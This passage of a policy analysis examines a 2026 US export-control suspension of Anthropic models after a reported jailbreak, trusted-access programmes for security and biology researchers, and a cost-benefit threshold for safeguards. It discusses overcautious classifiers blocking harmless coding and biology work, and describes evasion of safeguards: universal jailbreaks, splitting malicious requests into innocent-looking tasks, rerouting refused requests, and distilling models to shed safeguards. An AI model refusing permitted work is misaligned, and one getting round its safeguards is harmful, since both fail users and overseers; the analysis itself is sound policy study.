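Officials also worried about spies. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter in their talks.

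The jailbreak may have triggered the order without being the main reason for it. Citing The Washington Post, Herrera and Nolan report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos than officials had approved, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. If these worries drove the decision, better evidence about the jailbreak might not have changed it.

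### Eighteen days without the models

Customers still had Opus 4.8, and few can have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been available for less than four days. But Nolan reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain were already using Fable 5.

Security workers protested most loudly. On June 14, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the signatories wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". They also argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and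 exploiting flaws, according to SC Media.

These two claims are in tension. If other models were nearly as good, withholding Anthropic's did little for the government's aims but also did little harm to defenders. The first claim also fits Mythos 5 much better than Fable 5, whose classifiers already sent most security work to Opus 4.8.

The loss was more serious for the vetted organisations that had Mythos 5. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences. She said the order shortened the time they had for this work before attackers learned to make full use of similar tools. A flaw that one of these companies would have found in mid-June may have remained unfixed into July, but nobody appears to have counted such cases.

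The order also shut out people who were trying to make the models safer. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, pointed out in The Stack that during the ban the UK's AI Security Institute could not help Anthropic fix the weaknesses that worried the American government. On the published evidence, the UK institute had made more progress against Fable 5's safeguards than Amazon had.

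The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, cites The New York Times as observing that it could reach staff in allied countries such as Canada and Britain. An employer knows its workers' nationalities, so Anthropic could apply the rule as written inside the company, and a British researcher would lose access to a model that an American colleague could still legally use. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the order to persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China. Eighteen days was probably too short to test that prediction.

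Resilient Cyber writes that businesses began moving to cheaper models with downloadable weights while Fable 5 was offline, and that Chinese models came to handle over 60% of the traffic on the largest neutral service for routing requests. Price was already a reason to switch, so the order can't have caused all of this shift.

### The classifier that ended the order

Anthropic trained a new classifier while it negotiated with the government. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it before the relaunch. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

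The 99% figure shows little about how much protection the new classifier added. Blocked requests still went to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Someone who repeated Amazon's experiment could therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8. The classifier prevents harm only if the technique would also have unlocked something Opus 4.8 can't do, and no published test has shown that it would. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to block the behaviour would only make the model worse for defenders.

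Developers soon described the blocks. it-daily reports that Fable 5 would not search source code for unused lines without first switching to Opus. Programmers using C, C++ and Rust seemed to be affected most, and words such as "unsafe" or "hook" in a project's files could set off the classifiers. "Unsafe" is a keyword in Rust, so it appears in plenty of code unrelated to attacks.

Fable 5 had launched with an unusually wide safety margin, so these reports don't show how many of the mistakes came from the new classifier. Anthropic has not published a figure for the increase. The extra blocking continued after the order ended, and the company didn't announce a large drop in false positives until September, with Fable 5.1. Unlike the 18-day loss of Fable 5, this disruption had no clear end date for programmers whose debugging sometimes went to a weaker model.

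### A rule about something nobody could check

Americans lost access to both models, even though Lutnick's letter did not bar them, because the rule depended on nationality, which Anthropic could not see. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but a French student in Boston has an American address. A driving licence can confirm a name without proving citizenship. If a business has built its own product on the model, Anthropic may not know who the final users are.

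Even a fairly accurate check would have left the company at legal risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has 10 million users, 4 million of them foreign nationals, and a check stops 99% of the foreign nationals. It would still let 40,000 through, and the government could treat each one's access as an illegal export. A company facing criminal penalties will probably prefer to shut everyone out. Heavier penalties raise the accuracy a check needs before a company will rely on it.

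Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic had no time to ask users for passports. With a few weeks' notice, it could have done so and restored access for many Americans. They would have had to hand over a sensitive document, and Americans without passports would still have been locked out.

The partial approval of June 26 was easier to apply because it covered particular organisations. Anthropic already knew who these customers were, so it could restore Mythos 5 to them without working out the nationality of every Claude user. But organisations outside the approved group had to wait, and some of Anthropic's American and foreign partners still did not have Mythos 5 when the controls ended.

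The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need internal controls on users' nationality. If they build such controls, a future order could apply only to foreigners. This would spare Americans, but it might also make governments more willing to issue such an order. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that similar restrictions could return.

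### Judged by what officials knew on the day

Supporters of the order can argue that it is unfair to judge an emergency measure by later tests. On June 12, officials had a warning from a company that had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Other companies had called too. Anthropic had spent two months saying publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and Kahn quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought a company that kept describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. If the warning had been right, each day of delay could have helped a hostile intelligence service.

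This is a fair defence of acting quickly, but it doesn't excuse officials for skipping easy checks. Anthropic told them that same day that other models could do what Amazon had reported. Testing one of those models on the same code would probably have taken only hours. Officials could also have foreseen that a ban on foreigners would affect Americans too, because an online service would have no record of its users' nationalities.

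Officials could have tried less drastic measures first. For example, they could have asked Anthropic to send all programming work to Opus 4.8 for a few days, which would have annoyed programmers but let everyone else keep using Fable 5. They may have had reason to think asking was pointless if Sacks is right that Amodei refused any fix, but if Anthropic's account is right, they never gave the company a real chance to offer one.

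The defence also grew weaker the longer the controls stayed in place. By June 16, Anthropic's technical staff had met officials in Washington and Moussouris had published her assessment, but the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Ignorance can justify a ban for a weekend while somebody runs tests, but to justify 18 days, the government needed to show what it had learned, and it has not published any such evidence.

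The government handled OpenAI's next model differently. Thomas and colleagues report that in late June, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it only to a small group of vetted partners. Nobody lost a model they were already using, and OpenAI didn't have to work out which of its users were foreign.

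## Verified access: who gets in and who is left out

The June order sorted users by nationality, which Anthropic could not see. Trusted access programmes admit users based on what they can document, such as an employer, a professional certificate or a record of finding software flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI each run one programme for cybersecurity and one for biology. In early December 2026, an independent security researcher could apply to both cybersecurity programmes, but only at the lowest level. An independent biologist could not join OpenAI's biology programme and had no clear way to join Anthropic's.

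### The four programmes

Anthropic merged two security programmes into one in October, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). One of them was Project Glasswing, which had given selected organisations early access to Mythos models. The merged programme has three tiers:

- Defense Access covers investigating break-ins, analysing malware and checking whether suspected flaws are real.
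- Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development.
- Specialized Access adds authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and flight software. Anthropic reviews each applicant for this tier together with the US government.

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, now called Daybreak, has two levels. Blue is for defensive work, and Red adds advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. OpenAI's biology programme loosens the safeguards on its main models. A separate process controls access to GPT-Rosalind, the company's most capable model for biology.

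The table compares the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and in OpenAI's Daybreak guide and *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

| | Anthropic, cybersecurity | Anthropic, life sciences | OpenAI, cybersecurity | OpenAI, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations; individuals for the lowest tier only | Life science researchers, but access goes to "vetted organizations" | Organisations and governments; individuals aged 18 or over for Blue only | Organisations |
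| Proof required | Photo ID and possibly a selfie; registration details for organisations; evidence of offensive security work for higher tiers | Not stated | Proof of identity and a description of the planned work | Identity, affiliation and authority to sign; a purpose that fits the institution's mission |
| Main conditions | Data retention, with exemptions for some organisations; secure accounts | 30-day data retention by default | Authorised internal work only; zero data retention needs separate approval | Controls against misuse by staff; compensation for some claims against OpenAI |
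| Target waiting time | Two days for Defense; two weeks for Red Team, currently longer; none for Specialized | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Numbers admitted | About 200 organisations in Project Glasswing; no overall total | "First participants" by August | Not stated | Not stated |

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the project began with about 50 participants. The project's members are moving to the Specialized tier, so the figure doesn't show how many people the lower tiers have admitted or turned away.

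### An independent security researcher

A security researcher who lives on bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, needs a paid Claude plan to apply for Defense Access. She also has to describe her work and pass Anthropic's identity check. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, down from a target of seven business days in the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*. Help Net Security wrote at the time that individual researchers might qualify if they had a record of reporting vulnerabilities. The December rules don't list such a record as a requirement, but a beginner will have less work to describe.

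If she succeeds, she can use Mythos 5.2 with looser cybersecurity safeguards, as long as she lets Anthropic store her conversations. That is generous for an individual, since the public version blocks much of this work.

She can't get access for developing exploits or carrying out penetration tests, because only organisations can get Red Team Access. Anthropic compared the tiers on CyScenarioBench, the test of multi-stage attacks that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed. Help Net Security reports that Claude Opus 5.5 made 50 attempts with each set of safeguards. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The 46 blocks suggest that Defense Access would be of little use to a penetration tester, but they don't show that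 it fails defenders, because it isn't meant to permit whole attacks.

Registering a company might not help a researcher whose discoveries are all in her own name. A small testing firm normally has to be at least a year old, employ two testers with recognised certifications, and supply a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic waives these requirements for firms with certain other proofs, such as a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws. The credit has to be in the firm's name, so she would have to make another discovery to qualify that way. Her firm would also need background checks, devices that it controls, and separate approval before using the model on clients' systems.

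Independent researchers can join OpenAI's programme, but they now have to choose between the newest models and fewer refusals. OpenAI accepts individuals into Blue but not Red. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models. With only Blue, individuals get the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and on all the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models. In June, before renaming the programme, OpenAI offered verified defenders looser safeguards on GPT-5.5, its default model at the time.

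### A virologist at a large US university

The virologist has the right kind of employer for both biology programmes. Anthropic invites life science researchers to apply, and nothing in its published description excludes her university. But the description leaves out what documents she needs and how long she will wait. Joining the cybersecurity programme would not help, because it leaves the biology safeguards in place.

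At OpenAI, she will probably have to stop at the signature. Whoever submits the form must have authority to act for the organisation and must already have its internal approval, which few professors can give themselves. The university has to confirm that it has:

- misconduct policies and a way to report misconduct,
- basic controls on insider risk, the danger that a trusted member of staff misuses their access, and
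- a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme.

The university must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. If someone uses the university's access to break the terms and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the university has to pay. OpenAI exempts government bodies that cannot legally agree to this, which may include some state universities.

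A large university has lawyers and a research office that can deal with all this, but the virologist still has to persuade them to accept a new liability for a tool that perhaps only her laboratory wants. If they refuse, she can't apply on her own, whatever her qualifications, because the programme doesn't accept individuals.

One reason to rely on institutions is that a university knows its staff. It can notice when someone starts working on a pathogen unrelated to their project, and it can discipline them. OpenAI can see only the requests. A lone applicant may have a genuine doctorate but nobody nearby who would notice a change in her behaviour.

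### A biologist at a small Brazilian institute

Neither company publishes a rule that excludes Brazil from its biology programme. A biologist at a ten-person institute there is more likely to be excluded by the conditions that OpenAI sets for organisations. Her institute may have no formal channel for reporting misconduct and nobody responsible for insider threats. The director could take on both responsibilities, but the institute must also promise to pay for third parties' claims, which is harder to accept. The clause states no upper limit, and one large claim could exceed the institute's annual budget.

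She does not need an existing OpenAI business account to start. Applicants without an organisation number can select "N/A" on the form, and OpenAI's standard services agreement applies if the institute has not signed another one. OpenAI's Special Access Program is less open because it is for institutions with service agreements. OpenAI tells them to request an application from their account representative, and an institute whose staff pay for their own subscriptions is unlikely to have a representative.

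Her chances with Anthropic are harder to predict. Anthropic said in August that it was setting up its life sciences programme in partnership with the US government. In its cybersecurity programme, the company considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities or compel the organisation to give them access. Anthropic names no countries in this list. If it applies a similar test in biology, it could judge a foreign institute less favourably because of conditions that the institute can't change by submitting more documents.

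Anthropic has made ordinary access cheaper for laboratories like hers. In August it offered scientists 10,000 seats on a team subscription for one year, with standard seats free and larger ones at $15 a month. The head of the laboratory must apply and work at an academic or nonprofit research institution. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* is open to institutions worldwide and requires only one seat. But Anthropic made clear when it announced the offer that it does not change the block on her research.

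### What scientists say happened to them

The evidence that real scientists get stuck in this way is anecdotal. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber of about three years described leaving Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to work overnight before an August deadline. Codex stopped and displayed a message saying that eligible researchers could apply for trusted access. The subscriber worried that such access would favour selected institutions over ordinary academics, especially in countries such as Brazil, where researchers already have less equipment and computing power.

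OpenAI's system blocked a question from a virologist in Taiwan about whether the acidity inside cells changes while an enterovirus multiplies in them. The virologist said they paid for a personal subscription because their university had no institutional account and no budget for one. They tried to apply for trusted access, but the help centre's chatbot kept repeating the same instructions about setting up a workspace. The form accepts applicants without an organisation number, so the missing account may not have been a real obstacle, but applicants who can't find that out from the help centre are still excluded.

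Another poster, a PhD student in immunology, could not apply as an individual despite working at an American university and having already given OpenAI an ID. The student's department paid for their personal account. They estimated that the restrictions affected half of their work, and proposed a yearly check of each scientist's background, transcripts, grants and publications. The student recognised that even this proposal would favour Americans, because background checks are harder to run on researchers abroad.

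Only a handful of people complained in the thread, nobody verified their stories, and scientists who got access had little reason to join in, so the thread can't show how common the problem is. But the main complaint, that a scientist with a personal account cannot apply alone, is correct, because OpenAI offers the programme only to organisations. Several posters also said that paying for one's own account is normal in the life sciences. If they are right, the rule excludes many people who have respectable employers.

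### What the check itself costs

Companies often hire outside firms to check identity documents, and those firms may then keep copies. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed a breach at an outside supplier that may have exposed photos of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. No AI developer was involved, but the supplier held the same kind of data that these identity checks collect. A stolen passport scan stays useful to a fraudster for years, unlike a stolen password, which people can change in a minute.

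The World Bank estimated in the early 2020s that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, which leaves them with no document to show in an identity check. Few of them are likely to be professional virologists or security researchers, so this barrier matters much more if developers extend identity checks to ordinary users than it does for these four programmes.

Verification also produces errors. In July, Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake, but it did not estimate how many. Suppose 20,000 genuine defenders and 20 attackers apply, and the check rejects 2% of the defenders and 80% of the attackers (all invented numbers). It would reject 400 defenders and 16 attackers, so about 96% of the people turned away would be genuine. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which is a minor delay for a planned project but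 too long to wait during a break-in.

The four attackers who got through would be better off than without the programme, because they would have a model with fewer restrictions. Programmes therefore have to be stricter than an ordinary login, which is why they require extra documents and security controls. Anthropic's data retention rule adds a second safeguard by letting the company look for misuse by people who passed the check.

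Approved organisations can still end up without access because of administrative mistakes. At both companies, approval often has no effect until an administrator switches the access on. In Codex, Daybreak users also have to turn on a setting before making a request. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 people per organisation, and on its developer platform every administrator counts towards the limit. An organisation that exceeds the limit loses access in all its workspaces until it removes someone, so a security team that adds colleagues during an attack could lose access.

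### What the programmes make possible

Neither company lists an application fee, although Anthropic's cybersecurity programme requires a paid plan or an account with billing set up. A photo ID and a two-day wait are a small burden for an independent researcher if the model would otherwise refuse to help with much of her work. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get that access while Anthropic considers the rest of their application.

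Verified access can benefit people who never apply for it. Help Net Security reports that Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws were rated critical or high. Other models and ordinary testing would have found some of them anyway, and finding a flaw doesn't fix it. Still, a hospital's patients are safer if the hospital repairs a flaw that only a vetted partner was allowed to look for.

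Admitting only some users can set back the others, even compared with blocking everyone. Developers can argue that it doesn't, because the Brazilian biologist has the same tools whether or not the American virologist gets in. But she competes with American laboratories for grants and for the credit of publishing first, so she can lose ground when they gain access and she doesn't.

Trusted access may also make a broad public block easier to keep. Once the most influential specialists have access, they have less reason to complain about the restrictions on everyone else. Anthropic's record so far only partly supports this concern. While it was building the life sciences programme, the company kept reducing its blocks on everyday biology, but not those on the professional work for which scientists now have to apply for access.

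### What people use instead

The easiest option is to accept a weaker model. A biologist can make do with Claude's fallback answers, and a security researcher with Blue can stay on GPT-6 Sol.

Others switch providers, or say they will. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, the Taiwanese virologist wrote that OpenAI's policy was forcing them to move to other services. A diabetes researcher whose questions to GPT-6 Astra triggered an extra check at every turn lost patience and planned to go back to Claude. Anthropic also restricts biology, so a scientist who switches may be interrupted less but still not get the best tool.

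In cybersecurity, an organisation that can't qualify for access may be able to hire a firm that has. Anthropic lets approved firms apply to use its models on behalf of clients, provided their own staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work. A small hospital could benefit from Mythos this way without passing the checks itself, though it would have to pay the firm. Neither biology programme describes a similar arrangement.

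The last option is a model that anyone can download, which Hugging Face's security team chose when commercial models refused to help. When OpenAI launched its cybersecurity programme in February, it predicted that many models with strong hacking skills would soon be widely available, including some with downloadable weights, and gave this as a reason to get its own models to defenders quickly. If that prediction is right, people whom OpenAI rejects, honest or not, will increasingly be able to use other models.

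It is unclear how many people take each of these routes. A developer can count cancelled subscriptions, but it can't see what former customers use afterwards, and it may never hear of a scientist who read the requirements and didn't apply. The shift towards Chinese models in June isn't clear evidence either, because those models were also cheaper. The developer also can't monitor someone who switches to a downloadable model on her own computer. That matters little if she is a virologist studying enteroviruses, but the developer would lose sight of a weapon maker in the same way.

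## Do the costs defeat the case for acting on weaker evidence?

The argument that safeguards impose only a small burden leaves out biologists whose requests are blocked, programmers whose requests are rerouted and researchers who never applied for access. Counting the burdens on these people raises the amount of evidence needed to designate a model. Whether that rules out precautionary designations depends on how those burdens compare with the harm that safeguards prevent.

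### The threshold as a formula

Working out the threshold takes four quantities:

- p is the probability that the model is dangerous.
- L is the expected loss if the model is dangerous and nobody guards it.
- r is the share of that loss that the safeguard prevents, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect).
- C is the safeguard's full cost, including what users and third parties lose.

Without the safeguard, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − r) × L, but people also pay C, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. Requiring the safeguard therefore pays when the loss it prevents exceeds its cost:

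p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the evidence threshold:

p > C / (rL)

Suppose L is $10 billion and r is one half, so the safeguard would prevent $5 billion of expected loss if the model were dangerous. (The numbers here and in the worked examples below are invented.) The threshold is 0.2% if the safeguard costs $10 million and 10% if it costs $500 million. A developer that can say only that it cannot rule out the danger has a good case for the safeguard at 0.2%, but at 10% it would need to say how likely the danger is.

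Hidden costs could account for the whole difference. Say the developer spends $10 million on computing and staff, and 49,000 specialists each lose work worth $10,000. The full cost is $500 million, but the developer's accounts show only a fiftieth of it. If the developer relied on those accounts, it would set its threshold fifty times too low.

L is easy to overstate. It is the damage an attack would do, multiplied by the chance that an unguarded model would lead to one. If a pandemic would cost $1 trillion and that chance is 1%, L is $10 billion. Using the full $1 trillion as L would make the threshold a hundred times too low.

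The result is just as sensitive to r. If the safeguard prevents 5% of the loss instead of half, the first threshold rises from 0.2% to 2% and the second from 10% to 100%, which means that in the second case the safeguard would merely break even if the model were certain to be dangerous.

Nobody has published estimates of all four quantities for a real model. But the argument from cheapness relies on several premises about them, and there is evidence on most of those.

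### Whether the cost is small

The argument is most persuasive when C means the computing a safeguard needs, which Anthropic has cut to about 1% of what its model uses. The table compares who bore the burden in each of the eight cases and how it changed afterwards.

| Case | Who paid | Could the developer see the cost? | Did it fall over time? | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Programmers rerouted to an older model | Partly: it could count flags but not lost work | Unclear; complaints continued in April | An identity check could restore access but not lost work |
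| Anthropic's weapons classifiers | Anthropic (computing) and specialists (refusals) | Computing yes, specialists' losses no | Computing fell from about 24% to 1% | Yes, by changing the blocking threshold |
| Refusals in biology tests | Biologists | Refusals yes, their consequences no | No clear trend; some newer models refused more | Filters can change quickly, but abandoned projects stay lost |
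| Fable 5's biology block | Students at first, professional biologists throughout | Blocks yes, their consequences no | Sharply for everyday biology, little for research | Yes, but Anthropic still blocks most research |
| Refused security defenders | Defenders, and perhaps people using unrepaired software | Rarely | Yes: 60% fewer false positives with Fable 5.1 | Blocks yes, late repairs no |
| 30-day data retention | Firms that could not accept it, and users' privacy | Yes, because customers complained | For large firms, not for individuals | Anthropic suspended the rule for some firms, but nobody can recall leaked data |
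| The June order | Everyone who used the two models | Yes, but the government had imposed it | It ended after 18 days | Yes, though the new classifier's extra blocks remained |
| Verified access | Applicants, and people who could not apply | Applicants yes, others no | Target waits for the lowest security tier got shorter | Late approval does not restore lost time |

Burdens on users fell fastest where the developer could see them and had a commercial reason to act. Anthropic announced a replacement for its storage rule less than three months after imposing it, once large customers had objected. Professional biologists were still waiting for relief after five months. The danger of research on viruses explains part of this difference. But biologists also tend to bring an AI company less revenue than banks do, and the developer never receives complaints about much of what they lose.

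So the cost is small for a narrow classifier and probably large for a block on a whole field of work. Defenders of early action can correctly reply that a large cost raises the threshold for acting without defeating their argument. Even at $500 million, the threshold in the example is 10%, far short of proof. But they then have to drop the claim that almost any suspicion is enough.

C may also rise as models improve. A refusal barely slows a scientist down when the model is only slightly better than a search engine, but it can delay her work by months when the model's protein designs work several times as often as the field's average. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse it had found and stopped, Anthropic expects its models' impact to grow in both beneficial and harmful uses. If C and L both double, the threshold stays the same, but if C doubles while L hardly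 changes, perhaps because attackers still lack a laboratory, the threshold roughly doubles.

Developers' own costs also grow, so they can't assume that a safeguard that was cheap on last year's model will be cheap on the next one. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its highest level of cybersecurity danger. The company responded with stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and closer monitoring.

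### Undoing a mistaken designation

A biological weapons attack is irreversible and a developer can switch off a classifier in an afternoon, which is a reason to designate first and investigate afterwards. Anthropic can also widen or narrow the safety margin of its classifiers.

Switching off a safeguard prevents further losses, but it doesn't undo earlier ones, such as a researcher's missed deadline or a stolen passport scan. If a safeguard on a harmless model costs $10 million a month, reviewing it and switching it off after three months limits the waste to $30 million. If nobody reviews it for two years, the waste is $240 million.

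More troubling, developers seldom seem to use this option. No developer in the eight cases lifted a designation because later tests had shown the model to be harmless. They adjusted safeguards instead. When Anthropic made its hidden limits on AI development work visible, Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, welcomed the change but thought the company should have dropped that category of restriction entirely.

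Developers do learn more about their older models. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that tests had clearly shown Claude Opus 4 to be well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. The precautionary designation of Opus 4 in 2025 concerned people with only basic training, so this finding doesn't prove that the designation was a mistake. But such findings can reduce the harm from a mistaken designation only if someone is responsible for acting on them.

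### How much harm safeguards prevent

If r is close to zero, even strong evidence of danger can't justify the safeguard. Critics can point out that expert testers keep bypassing safeguards. By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

But the safeguards had become much harder to defeat. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one model's biology safeguards and more than 7 hours to defeat those of a model released six months later. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

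In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies attributes such gains mainly to developers' investment, not to models becoming more capable. On one model, the team needed about 5 hours to break the biology safeguards but only about 10 minutes to break those for other kinds of harm. This is a point in favour of early designation, because greater capability alone doesn't make a model much harder to misuse, so someone has to decide to protect it. It also means that a designation achieves little unless the developer then spends money on the safeguards.

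The record is weaker in cybersecurity. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's testers found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI has since improved its models' own refusals. In one set of its jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, ten independent attempts would still have a 59% chance of at least one success, although classifiers and account bans would reduce that chance.

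r depends on who the attackers are, so none of these figures is r itself. The need for seven hours of expert work might stop an angry student but would hardly slow a state weapons programme. If half of the expected loss comes from novices, and the safeguard prevents 80% of that half but only 10% of the rest, r is 0.45. Two people who agree about every jailbreak test can therefore still disagree about r, because one worries about lone amateurs and the other about governments.

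There is some evidence that models help amateurs. AISI found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. Both results concern written or computer work, which is easier than producing a virus in a laboratory.

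The novices in the second study also had little trouble with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants found it easy enough to get information relevant to dual-use work, which suggests a very low r for 2025 models. However, only 11% used Claude Opus 4, the model Anthropic had placed under its stricter protections, so the result is poor evidence about the classifiers that matter most here.

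#### What Anthropic found on its own service

Anthropic's September report contains the most detailed public evidence from real use. It describes five research projects that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The users had evaded the company's regional restrictions or hidden who they were, and the classifiers had very different effects on their work:

- In one case, a classifier blocked every request for help with a grant application. The application proposed making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, in work planned at a military research institute.
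- In another, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models kept this person on two of Anthropic's weakest ones, which gave mainly clerical help.
- Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.
- Two projects on venoms and toxins went ahead largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts working on new compounds.

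The bird flu case is good evidence that a safeguard can deny someone a stronger model's help. In the chikungunya case, the safeguard blocked what it was meant to block, but it probably prevented much less harm than the number of blocked requests would suggest. The platform the researchers used to reach Claude began sending refused requests to more permissive models, and its operator regained access within days of a ban. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its written results.

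It may have prevented none, since Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. News coverage made the findings sound more alarming. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips wrote for CNN that the company had identified about 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity" in 30 days. Anthropic had written that most of the 35, all linked to institutions of adversarial states, were ordinary civilian science.

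In the same report, Anthropic found no hacking on the Fable or Mythos models, which it credits partly to their safeguards. But the public could use Fable 5 for only about two of the nine months it covers, and attackers did a great deal of damage with the company's older models. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the user split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks.

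#### Attackers who switch models

The chikungunya case points to the main limit on r, which is that attackers can go elsewhere. In July 2026, AISI found that the best downloadable models matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. Copying may narrow the gap further. Anthropic reports that a model trained on Claude's answers can gain dangerous abilities without inheriting Claude's safeguards, and that operators affiliated with Alibaba collected over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

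A safeguard on the best model therefore mostly delays misuse. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare before an ability becomes cheap and widespread. If attackers would otherwise use a dangerous ability for three years, a six-month delay would prevent about a sixth of the loss. The thresholds in the first example then become 0.6% and 30%. They would be lower if defenders used the six months well, for example by repairing software or stockpiling vaccines.

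In cybersecurity, r also has to be net of any losses the safeguard causes by delaying defenders' repairs. This matters less in biology, where a refusal rarely interrupts the response to an attack in progress, although a delayed vaccine could matter a great deal in an epidemic.

On this evidence, r is well above zero for novices seeking help with known biological weapons. It is probably small for state laboratories and for hackers who can manage with a slightly older model. The case for acting on weak evidence is therefore stronger when the concern is novices.

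### Starting with the mildest safeguard

If a developer can start with a mild safeguard and add to it as evidence accumulates, C stays low while p is uncertain. For example, suppose L is $10 billion. A narrow block costs $20 million and prevents 40% of the loss, while a broad block costs $200 million and prevents 50%.

| | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Threshold | Net benefit if p is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
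| Narrow block instead of none | $20 million | 40% | 0.5% | $180 million |
| Broad block instead of none | $200 million | 50% | 4% | $50 million |
| Broad block instead of narrow | $180 million more | 10 points more | 18% | −$130 million |

At a 5% probability of danger, the broad block is better than nothing, but the narrow block is better still. A developer that compared the broad block only with doing nothing would adopt it anyway. The extra breadth is justified only if the probability of danger is above 18%. Evidence that is strong enough for a designation may therefore be too weak to justify the broadest version of the safeguard.

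Developers can object that they don't know in advance which narrow block would work. Anthropic gave this kind of doubt as its reason for widening the biology block on Fable 5. If a narrow block misses most of the danger, its r might be 5% instead of 40%, and the broad block would be better.

This is a good defence of starting with a broad safeguard when a developer is unsure which requests are dangerous. It doesn't cover requests that nobody thinks are dangerous, such as questions about mitochondria. The defence also weakens with time, because the developer can use the first weeks of real traffic to find out what the safeguard is blocking.

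Developers can also narrow a safeguard by restricting fewer people. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to be able to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Most people never notice the stricter setting. But a penetration tester's ordinary work looks risky, so this approach can reduce the total burden while concentrating it on the specialists who already bear most of it.

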